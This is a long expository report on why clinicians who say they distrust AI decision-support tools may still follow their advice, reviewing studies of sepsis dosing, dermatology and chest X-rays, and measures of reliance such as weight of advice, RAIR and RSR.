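# Clinicians who distrust AI advice yet follow it: the gap between stated trust and actual reliance

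## What it means to distrust AI advice and still follow it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk estimate or a drug dose. A growing share uses artificial intelligence (AI) trained on earlier patients' records or scans. Some clinicians who think little of this software still change their decisions when they see its advice.

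Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and the doctor has to choose the dose of each. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed intensive care doctors real patients' data on a screen and asked them to choose both doses for the next hour. For some patients, the screen also showed doses suggested by a research system called the AI Clinician. At the end, the doctors rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to use such a system.

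A doctor in this set-up might give 100 millilitres of fluid an hour if left to herself (the numbers are invented). The system suggests 200, and she enters 150. She then sincerely gives the system a 2 on the questionnaire. She hasn't obviously done anything wrong, or even inconsistent, but a hospital that read only her questionnaire would have a poor idea of how the software affected her prescription.

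### Who advises and who decides

The two numbers the doctor sees in this example are based on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician's developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of patients in a similar condition. For each group, the system uses those records to estimate which of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses gives patients the best chance of survival. It then matches a new patient to the closest group and recommends that group's doses.

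Not all decision support is as ambitious. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists tools ranging from computerised alerts and reminders to order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a given condition) and help with diagnosis. With all of these tools, the software advises and the clinician decides. Clinicians tend to see it that way too. The physicians who tried out a system for *Nothing works without the doctor* thought it unlikely that software would displace their own responsibility for a decision.

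### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

The distinction between trust and reliance is central to this report and predates medical AI. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people who work with automated machinery, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does.

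Several steps lie between trust and reliance. Lee and See borrow a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator can trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence can also intervene, so trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See had autopilots and paper mills in mind, where relying on a machine often takes a deliberate act. When advice appears on a clinician's screen unasked, disregarding it may be what takes effort.

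Trust is an attitude and can't be observed directly, so researchers work with stated trust, which is what a clinician reports about a tool, or about one piece of its advice, on a rating scale or in an interview. Reliance is the observable effect of the advice on the decision. Researchers have several formulas for it, all of which have to distinguish reliance from agreement. If the doctor would have given 200 millilitres anyway and the AI recommends the same amount, they agree, but the AI has changed nothing. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, make this objection to studies that count only how often people end up agreeing with the AI.

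Researchers do not always use these terms in the same way. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) compares two experiments that both set out to measure trust. One measured the percentage of cases in which people went with the machine's prediction, and the other used a questionnaire score. Two such experiments may get different results without contradicting each other, because they measure different things. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that researchers who only use questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will (or won't) rely on a system, while those who only observe behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it.

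A doctor who rates their trust in an AI tool as 2 out of 5 has reported an opinion of it, even if "trust" is the wrong word for that opinion. Some philosophers think it is the wrong word, because trusting someone involves accepting that they could betray you, and a machine can't betray anyone. On this view, people can only rely on machines. The objection has some merit, but it makes little difference to interpreting clinicians' ratings.

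### Four combinations

Opinion and action can each go either way. With the same invented patient, whose doctor would give 100 millilitres unaided and sees a suggestion of 200, the possibilities look like this:

| | Follows the advice | Ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the tool** | Rates it 4 out of 5, enters 180 | Rates it 4 out of 5, enters 100 |
| **Distrusts the tool** | Rates it 2 out of 5, enters 180 | Rates it 2 out of 5, enters 100 |

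Most people would expect clinicians to follow AI advice they trust and ignore advice they distrust. An AI expert interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* expected the same: "If they trust, they trust completely; if they distrust, they distrust completely."

A clinician can be suspicious of AI advice and still be influenced by it. One physician in *Nothing works without the doctor* described doctors as "professionally suspicious" but said of the system's risk prediction that "it immediately gives me a direction in which I think". This remark describes the physician's thinking rather than an actual decision. Clinicians may also follow advice without much conviction. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using the AI Clinician. One would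 have tried fluid on their own but was willing to start a vasopressor as the AI recommended: "I'm comfortable doing what they say. I think it's a coin toss anyway."

Other clinicians trust AI advice but ignore it. *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* describes interviews with pharmacists about an AI tool for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic. The pharmacists were keen on the tool, but most of them would not change their own calculation when the tool's dose differed from it.

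The evidence is easy to misread without also counting the opposite case, clinicians who trust AI advice but ignore it. Suppose that 50 of 100 clinicians distrust a tool, 60 follow its advice, and the two are unrelated. Then about 30 will distrust the tool and follow it, and about 20 will trust it and ignore it. Someone who looked only at the 30 could conclude that doctors secretly depend on machines, while someone who looked only at the 20 could conclude that doctors are too stubborn to use a tool they admire. The simpler reading is that, in this group, trust in the tool doesn't predict whether a clinician follows it. To show something stronger, such as that distrust makes people follow advice more, a study would have to find more than 30 clinicians who distrust the tool and follow it.

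"Perception-behaviour gap" is a convenient name for a mismatch, in either direction, between what clinicians say about AI advice and how they act on it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) described a discrepancy between physicians' reported perceptions and their actual behaviour in an experiment with chest X-rays.

The four boxes sort decisions better than they sort people. In the think-aloud sessions, one clinician rejected a recommended vasopressor dose, saying "Yeah, I don't think so", but followed the AI's recommendation for another patient, about whom the clinician felt ambivalent. A general opinion of a tool is different from an opinion of one piece of its advice, and questionnaires at the end of a session usually measure the general opinion.

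Following is also a matter of degree. Many clinicians in a study by Sivaraman and colleagues followed the recommendation only in part, which the researchers call "negotiation". They took the recommended fluid but not the vasopressor, accepted the drug but changed the amount, or agreed with the plan but delayed part of it for a couple of hours. Others kept their own plan but felt less sure of it. One said that the recommendation "made me question more than I would've", but stayed with the original decision. By the definition used here, that clinician did not rely on the AI, even though it seems to have had some effect.

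### When following is right and when it is wrong

Good AI advice is worth following, even for a sceptic who thinks the tool's judgement is worse than her own. Suppose the doctor believes that the tool's squared error is, on average, twice as large as hers, that their errors are independent, and that neither tends to err high or low. Her best estimate then moves a third of the way towards the tool's, from 100 millilitres to about 133. Moving her dose is therefore consistent with rating the tool below her own judgement. If she instead thinks the tool has a systematic fault, such as recommending too much fluid for every patient with a weak heart, she should correct for it in those patients, or disregard the tool if she can't. A low mark on a five-point scale doesn't show which of these two kinds of distrust she has.

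Patients need clinicians to follow the right pieces of AI advice. Over-reliance is following AI advice that is wrong, as when a family doctor rightly suspects that a mole is cancerous but drops the referral because the software classes it as harmless. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* gives the example of an endoscopist who disregards a correct indication from the software in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer.

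Both terms make sense only when somebody knows the right answer. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, but nobody knows the right fluid dose for a patient with sepsis, because experts disagree and the same patient can't receive two treatments to see which works better. A study of sepsis dosing can therefore measure how much doctors changed their doses after seeing AI advice, but not whether they changed them too much.

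Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that people invoke to explain why over-reliance or under-reliance happens. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without looking for contrary evidence, or despite it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it as clinicians no longer searching for confirmation once the system has given its guidance. The FDA divides the resulting errors into commission, which is following incorrect advice, and omission, which is failing to act because no prompt came. In electronic prescribing, the setting of *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a doctor makes an error of commission by canceling a suitable drug because of a false alert, and an error of omission by signing a dangerous order because no alert appeared.

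Algorithm aversion is the tendency to rate advice lower because it comes from an algorithm. For example, a radiologist might rate the same written finding lower when she believes software wrote it than when she believes a colleague did. Aversion and under-reliance can occur separately. An endoscopist who disregards correct AI advice might have overruled a human colleague just as quickly because she trusts her own eyes, and the radiologist might rate the software's finding lower but still copy it into the report.

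Definitions in the medical literature don't always separate trust from reliance. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes automation bias as excessive trust in AI recommendations. Taken literally, this means a clinician who distrusts AI can't have automation bias, which excludes the case that needs investigating. The FDA's wording, a propensity to over-rely, leaves open the empirical question of whether clinicians who over-rely also trust too much.

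### Why the gap matters

Much of the case for using imperfect AI in clinics relies on clinicians to check its output. US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it is meant to support the clinician's judgement. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this second condition because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review. The condition concerns what the software's makers intend and what information they provide. It does not require anyone to record how often clinicians follow bad recommendations, though the FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests.

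*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act similarly requires makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. For AI in medical devices, these duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. But a doctor can know that people over-rely on machines, be able to override the output, and still enter 150.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor in a busy emergency department where the guideline tells her to use an AI system for each patient with chest pain. Formally, the system advises and she decides, but whether that happens in practice on a crowded shift is an empirical question. A 2026 review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, warns that the clinician's responsibility can become a default legal position that does not by itself prevent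 foreseeable failures.

Doctors protect patients by telling correct AI advice from incorrect and acting on the difference, an ability that Raees and Papangelis call appropriate reliance. General scepticism does not provide this skill. A doctor who discounts every suggestion by half halves the influence of correct and incorrect advice alike, and one who voices distrust but follows the advice anyway catches none of its errors.

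The people who evaluate these tools do not routinely check whether doctors' stated trust matches their reliance on the advice. Raees and Papangelis find that research on human decisions with AI, in medicine and elsewhere, has mainly used measures of trust to judge how people use a system in practice. A hospital that runs a satisfaction survey after a trial does much the same. If most of its doctors call the tool unhelpful, managers may conclude that it can do little harm, and if most praise it, that it is doing some good. Neither conclusion follows unless somebody has also compared doctors' decisions with and without the advice.

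## How stated trust and actual reliance are measured

Researchers ask clinicians what they think of AI advice, and the answers depend a good deal on the topic and timing of the questions.

The broadest questions are about AI in general. For *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, nurses rated eight statements from 1 to 5, including "I would rely on AI without hesitation". A nurse can fill in a scale like this without ever having used a clinical AI tool. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) object that existing scales measure trust in generic technology, or how trustworthy it seems. They built a scale for AI health advice, but it is for the public rather than clinicians. A general score also averages over situations that clinicians treat differently. Of the 57 acute-care respondents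 in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% said they would trust AI with a stable ward patient, but only 44% with a critically ill one.

Other researchers ask about one piece of advice at a time. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 nurses and physicians 21 vignettes (written patient cases), each with an AI recommendation. The clinicians accepted or rejected the recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. The last rating is a forecast of the clinician's own behaviour, as is the nurses' statement about relying on AI without hesitation. Scores that include such forecasts should predict reliance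 better than scores that measure only opinion.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, showed 28 breast cancer clinicians four versions of a diagnostic tool. After each version they asked, among other things, whether its classifications were easy to understand. A high rating for an explanation is weak evidence of trust in the tool, because a clinician can understand the explanation and conclude from it that the advice is wrong.

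The remaining common question is whether clinicians intend to use AI. Choudhury and colleagues measured this before the first case, as agreement with "I would like to use AI in my clinical practice". Nagendran and colleagues asked at the end of the sepsis experiment. Answers given at the end reflect how well the tool performed during the session as well as the clinician's prior attitude. Rezaeian and colleagues asked about trust before, during and after the session. Clinicians' trust in the tool's individual suggestions was 0.75 to 0.94 points higher, on a five-point scale, than their earlier trust in AI systems for their field. Some of that rise may come from experience with the tool, and some from asking a different question.

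### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the AI's advice. This rate can be high even when the advice has had almost no effect.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each, with help from an AI tool. Eight of the radiologists recorded their own diagnoses before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's on 89% of findings. But they revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's, so nearly all of that agreement existed beforehand. Most of it was agreement that a finding was absent, because the AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings and two readers who each mark few findings will agree most of the time.

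Some studies record agreement as an opinion rather than a behaviour. In the breast cancer experiment, clinicians saw an AI suggestion and used one slider to rate how much they agreed with it and another to rate how much they trusted it. Only those who disagreed had to enter their own diagnosis. Rezaeian and colleagues class the agreement rating as a behavioural measure and report a correlation of 0.85 between it and trust. But both ratings are opinions that the same person gave on the same screen, so the correlation is not strong evidence that trust goes with reliance.

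The switch rate comes closer to measuring influence, because it counts how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis describe it in their main text as a percentage of decisions, but in their appendix as a percentage of decisions on which the person and the AI first disagreed. The eight radiologists' 70 revisions were 0.7% of all findings, or about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed. The 5% is more informative, because a radiologist who already agrees with the AI cannot switch to its answer.

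Researchers can calculate a switch rate only if clinicians give an answer before they see the advice. Without that first answer, a doctor who enters 150 millilitres after seeing a suggestion of 200 might have moved halfway from 100, or might have planned to enter 150 all along. Researchers can instead show the advice to a random subset of clinicians and compare their decisions with those of the rest. This measures the average effect of the advice, but it doesn't identify which clinicians were affected, so it can't show whether they were the ones who trusted it.

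Fogliato and colleagues used another way to detect influence without first answers. The other 11 radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, including a percentage for each finding and, from 60% upwards, a red triangle. They reported 20% of the findings that the AI put at 55 to 59%, but 48% of those it put at 60 to 65%. X-rays just below and just above 60% should be much alike, so a jump of that size suggests that the triangle was swaying the radiologists as a group.

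Asking clinicians for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice may change the behaviour under study. The 11 radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start followed 71% of its flags, compared with 65% for the eight who had to commit to an answer first, and they also rated the tool as more useful. The groups were small, and the difference in flags followed was significant only at the lenient threshold the researchers had chosen (p = 0.07, against a limit of 0.1). Still, it is plausible that people dislike revising an answer they have just given. If so, experiments that record a first answer will tend to understate how much clinicians rely on a tool that displays its advice immediately.

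### How far a dose moves

Doses and risk estimates can move part of the way towards the advice, and a count of switches misses this. The usual measure here is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a doctor would give 100 millilitres an hour, sees a suggestion of 200 and enters 150, the weight she gives the advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The formula comes from psychology experiments in which people estimate something, hear an adviser's estimate and then answer again. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mean weight in such experiments is typically about 0.3.

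The formula gives odd results once the final dose falls outside the range between the first dose and the advice, or when the first dose is close to the advice:

| First dose | Advice | Final dose | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 150 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 250 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 200 | 80 | −0.2 |
| 190 | 200 | 220 | 3 |
| 200 | 200 | any | undefined |

When the first dose equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, and researchers have to drop the case. This is usually rare, occurring in 0.67% of cases in one experiment in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* and 2.33% in *Belief Revision and Delusions*. It would be more common with a good tool and competent doctors, because their doses should often match.

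Researchers handle weights below 0 or above 1 in different ways. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* keeps values between −1 and 2 and discards the rest. The formula in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* ignores the direction of the move, so a doctor who lowers her estimate from 100 to 80 after seeing a suggestion of 200 would get a weight of 0.2, as if she had moved slightly towards the advice. This matters in a study of distrust because some clinicians may well move away from advice they dislike.

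Different behavior can also produce the same average weight. A mean of 0.3 could come from ten doctors who each move 30% of the way toward the advice, or from seven who ignore it and three who copy it. If the suggested dose is dangerous, ten patients get a dose that is somewhat off in the first case, while three get the full dangerous dose in the second. Love and colleagues recount that Soll and Larrick plotted individual weights in an earlier experiment and found clusters at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of ignoring the advice, splitting the difference and copying it.

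The weight is also a poor measure of how much the treatment changed. A doctor who goes from 190 to 200 has a weight of 1 but has barely altered the treatment, whereas the doctor with a weight of 0.5 has raised her dose by half. People may also weigh advice differently depending on how far it is from their own initial judgment. Love and colleagues cite one experiment in which distant advice counted for less, one in which it counted for more, and one in which distance made no difference. So two tools with different average weights may differ only in how far their suggestions are from what doctors would have done anyway.

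### Separating good reliance from bad

A weight of 0.5 is good news if the advice was right and bad news if it was wrong. Where somebody knows the right answer, researchers can count the two separately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of ratios for doing this:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
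- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100%. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. Both ratios exclude cases in which the person's first answer matches the advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) write in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that reliance "cannot be inferred" in these cases, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or kept to their own view. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the ratios miss any influence the AI has by reassuring someone who was wavering.

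A dermatology experiment shows how the ratios work. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system in which a language model searches medical texts, answers a question and displays the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. The invitations did not mention that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

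The 736 decisions divide up as follows (the sizes of the groups in which both were right or both were wrong come from subtracting the published figures):

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 decisions, of which 6 became wrong | 48 decisions, of which 31 stayed right |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 decisions, of which 110 became right | 44 decisions, of which none became right |

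RAIR is 110 out of 171, or 64%, and RSR is 31 out of 48, or 65%. When CORA contradicted the physicians, they gave up their answer 64% of the time if they were wrong and 35% of the time if they were right, so they were distinguishing good advice from bad to some extent.

The results look better when measured by overall accuracy, which rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with CORA's help. But a physician who had copied CORA every time would have scored 87.5% (644 of 736), higher than the real physicians, while catching none of its mistakes. Anyone who wants doctors to act as a check on the software therefore needs to know the RSR, because accuracy doesn't show it.

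The six physicians' answers that went from right to wrong after CORA had agreed with them can't be cases of following bad advice. Perhaps the physicians had second thoughts or clicked the wrong option. Some of the 110 corrections may also have come from a second look rather than from the advice. Finding out how many would have required a group that reconsidered without help, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had none.

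Reliance depended heavily on what the physicians made of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA, they were more than twice as likely to accept a correction they needed. They were also far more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, which they did in 15 of 23 cases. This opinion does correspond closely to behaviour, but it is about a particular passage rather than the tool.

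It is harder to tell whether the physicians' judgments of the citations affected their reliance on CORA or the other way around. They judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer and just before making their final choice, so those already leaning toward that answer may have judged the citations more favorably. The researchers told them to judge the citations without regard to whether the answer was correct, but did not randomly vary citation quality. The RSR figures also come from very few decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%.

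### No agreed measure

Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and kept 22 of 729 results. Of these, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 a rate of over-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR, 8 the agreement rate, 8 the switch rate, and only 1 the weight of advice.

"Over-reliance" has several meanings. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who gives a wrong final answer after wrong advice has over-relied, even if their first answer was also wrong. Schemmer and colleagues count only people whose first answer was right. Of the 22 experiments, ten used the traditional definition, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, and two used a third scheme that separately labels all eight combinations of right and wrong first answers, advice and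 final answers.

Papers could report very different over-reliance rates for the same physicians, depending on the definition they use. In the CORA experiment, the 46 physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, a rate of 35%. The traditional view also counts the 44 cases in which both were wrong from the start, which raises the rate to 61 out of 92, or 66%. The 66% may be slightly too high, because a physician and CORA can choose different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question. The formula in the appendix to the review divides the 17 by all cases of initial disagreement, of which there were at least 219, and gives 8% or less.

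In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, not experts. Schemmer and colleagues tried out RAIR and RSR on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without help, they were right about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, so they had little reason to prefer their own judgement to the software's. A dermatologist with years of training has more reason to. The experiments were larger, averaging about 309 participants, several times the number in any of the experiments with clinicians described so far in this section. Twenty of them also recorded a first answer, which Choudhury and colleagues did not.

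Raees and Papangelis list trust ratings for only nine of the 22 experiments, but at least ten collected them, since Schemmer and colleagues also asked about trust. An experiment without trust ratings can't show whether stated trust and reliance are related.

### Three findings that all get called a gap

When researchers report that trust and behaviour come apart, they may mean any of three things, and each needs different data.

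Researchers who report a gap between trust and reliance may be comparing group averages. Suppose one group of clinicians sees advice with an explanation and rates it higher than a group that sees the same advice without one, but both groups follow it equally often. Researchers can show this from each group's average rating and average reliance, ideally with clinicians assigned at random, without matching each person's rating to their own decisions. The hotel review experiment had the reverse result. Explanations raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a borderline effect (p = 0.05), while average stated trust stayed at about 4.4 out of 7. Trust may still have mattered, since the people within each group who trusted the AI more might have followed it more.

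That claim is about individuals, so testing it requires a rating from each person and a measure of the same person's reliance over several cases. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who expressed more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means their stated attitudes accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice. Experiments on clinicians are often too small to detect a link of this strength. With 20 participants, even an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4.

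Finally, by a gap researchers may mean that clinicians accept particular pieces of advice that they themselves rated poorly. This requires a rating and a decision for the same advice, from the same clinician. In Choudhury and colleagues' vignette experiment, participants rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower, on the seven-point scale, than their trust in right ones, yet they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations. They might have given high ratings to the 374 they accepted and low ratings to the 374 they rejected. Every decision would then match its rating, and the average would still be lower for wrong advice, so these totals can't show whether participants accepted advice they distrusted. Acceptance fell along with trust, from 84% of right recommendations to 50% of wrong ones. To establish a gap, researchers would have to count the accepted recommendations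 that had low ratings, and decide what counts as low for a clinician who seldom gives anything more than a 4.

These findings can occur separately. If every clinician rates a tool 2 out of 5 and follows half of its advice, the ratings can't correlate with reliance because they don't vary, yet the clinicians are still following half the advice of a tool they rate poorly. Accept-or-reject clicks don't show whether the advice changed their decisions, because a nurse who clicks "accept" on a recommendation she rated 2 out of 7 may have been about to do the same thing anyway.

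## Chest X-ray experiments that varied the label on the advice

Clinicians may rate AI advice poorly because the advice is bad or because it came from AI. To separate these explanations, researchers can give all the clinicians the same advice, telling some that software produced it and others that a colleague did. If they assign these labels at random, any systematic difference between the groups comes from the label. Gaube and colleagues used this design in their 2021 experiment and described a discrepancy between physicians' perceptions and their behaviour.

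The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice consisting of findings and a diagnosis. Human experts wrote all the advice. Some participants read that it came from CHEST-AI, "a well-trained, deep-learning-based artificial intelligence (AI) model", and the rest that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on a par with experts in the field. Each participant saw only one label, because people who saw both might have adjusted their ratings to fit their views on AI.

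Each participant received accurate advice in six cases and inaccurate advice in two, chosen at random. The inaccurate advice included plausible findings that supported the wrong diagnosis.

Participants answered four questions about each piece of advice, from 1 to 7: how much they agreed with the findings, how useful they found them, how much they trusted the source, and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues combined the answers into a rating of advice quality. Trust in the source is only one part of that rating, and agreement with the findings overlaps with the diagnosis.

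Participants then accepted the suggested diagnosis, accepted it with a slight modification, or rejected it and gave their own. A response counted as a correct diagnosis if the physician accepted accurate advice or rejected inaccurate advice, regardless of the diagnosis they gave instead. "Diagnostic accuracy" in this experiment is therefore another measure of how often physicians agreed with the advice.

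### Ratings and diagnoses

Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when they thought it came from the AI, about half the 1.00 points they took off for wrong advice. The other physicians rated AI-labelled advice 0.22 points lower, which was not statistically significant, and Gaube and colleagues concluded that only the radiologists showed algorithm aversion. But the difference between 0.53 and 0.22 could easily be chance (z ≈ 1.4, p ≈ 0.16), so the experiment does not establish that radiologists marked down AI-labelled advice more than other physicians did.

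Radiologists did 40% better at diagnosis with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. The label made no significant difference in either group.

Gaube and colleagues were surprised that the radiologists' aversion to AI advice "did not affect their reliance on it". They suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to change decisions, or that the radiologists' ratings did not reflect their actual views, perhaps because they gave answers that seemed socially desirable. They also suspect that physicians anchored on the suggested diagnosis, whatever its source.

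### Did the advice change the diagnoses at all?

Each X-ray came with accurate advice for some participants and inaccurate advice for others, so comparing the two groups' diagnoses can help distinguish reliance on the advice from agreement with it. Without this variation, the two would be impossible to tell apart, because no group of physicians diagnosed the patients without advice and nobody recorded a diagnosis before seeing the advice.

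Physicians scored much lower with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice under both labels, so the advice must have been changing their diagnoses. A physician who settled on a diagnosis before comparing it with the advice would have scored at least as well with inaccurate advice, because rejecting inaccurate advice counted as correct even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. In the published model for radiologists, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 11 times as high with accurate advice as with inaccurate advice under one label, and about 8 times as high under the other.

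The design can't show how many of the errors physicians would have made anyway. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection on chest X-rays, included readings without AI. Radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities on their own, and 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. Their false alarm rate rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0% when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. So nearly all the misses made with wrong advice were due to the advice, but most of the false alarms would have happened without it.

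Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* did give a first answer before seeing the AI's output, then interpreted the X-rays again. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8% overall and by 9.6% among students. These drops are far smaller than the 40% in the label experiment. The tasks and participants differed, but asking for a first answer may also have reduced reliance, as it may have among the veterinary radiologists.

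### Who followed the wrong advice

Among the 138 radiologists, 27.5% accepted both pieces of inaccurate advice and 28.3% (39) rejected both. Among the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both. Gaube and colleagues call those who accepted both "susceptible". *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' summary for general readers, states that all physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice. That is true of both specialties on average, but not of the 39 radiologists who rejected both pieces.

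It is tempting to read these shares as types of doctor, the gullible and the critical. With only two pieces of wrong advice each, though, a group of identical doctors would also divide this way. Taken together, the radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong advice and the others about 62%. If every physician in a group had accepted wrong advice with that same probability, the shares would have looked like this:

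| Wrong advice accepted | Radiologists, actual | Radiologists, if all alike | Others, actual | Others, if all alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pieces | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.7% |
| One piece | 44.2% | 50.0% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Neither | 28.3% | 25.4% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

The actual shares are slightly more spread out than the hypothetical ones, but by no more than chance could produce. Some physicians probably are more susceptible than others, but two cases per person are too few to identify them. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including attitude toward AI, predicted susceptibility. This is only weak evidence that a physician's stated attitude is unrelated to whether they follow bad advice, because a score based on two cases is mostly noise and some of the physicians thought the advice came from a human.

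Wrong advice was especially harmful on two X-rays chosen because physicians often miss disease behind the heart or at the tips of the lungs.

Physicians read the cases online, in a viewer that let them zoom and adjust the contrast. According to the invitation, all eight cases would take 10 to 15 minutes, which is less than two minutes per patient, including the ratings. No real patient depended on the answers. Gaube and colleagues accept that these conditions could have made physicians less careful or more reliant on the advice, but point out that some participants, including 13% of the radiologists, still made no mistakes.

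### "No significant difference" is not "equal influence"

The idea that radiologists distrusted the AI but followed it just as much rests on two p-values for the label's effect on diagnoses, 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for the other physicians. Both are above 0.05, so the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. A confidence interval shows how large the effect could be.

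For radiologists, the published coefficient for the label is 0.32, with a standard error of 0.24. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

0.32 ± 1.96 × 0.24 = −0.15 to 0.79

These are logarithms of odds ratios. Converted back, the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.20, so the odds of a correct diagnosis under one label could be anything from 14% lower to more than twice as high as under the other. The same calculation for each result gives:

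| Effect of the label (95% interval) | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Points added to the rating by the human label | 0.53 (0.24 to 0.82) | 0.22 (−0.09 to 0.53) |
| Odds ratio for a correct diagnosis | 1.38 (0.86 to 2.20) | 1.36 (0.96 to 1.94) |

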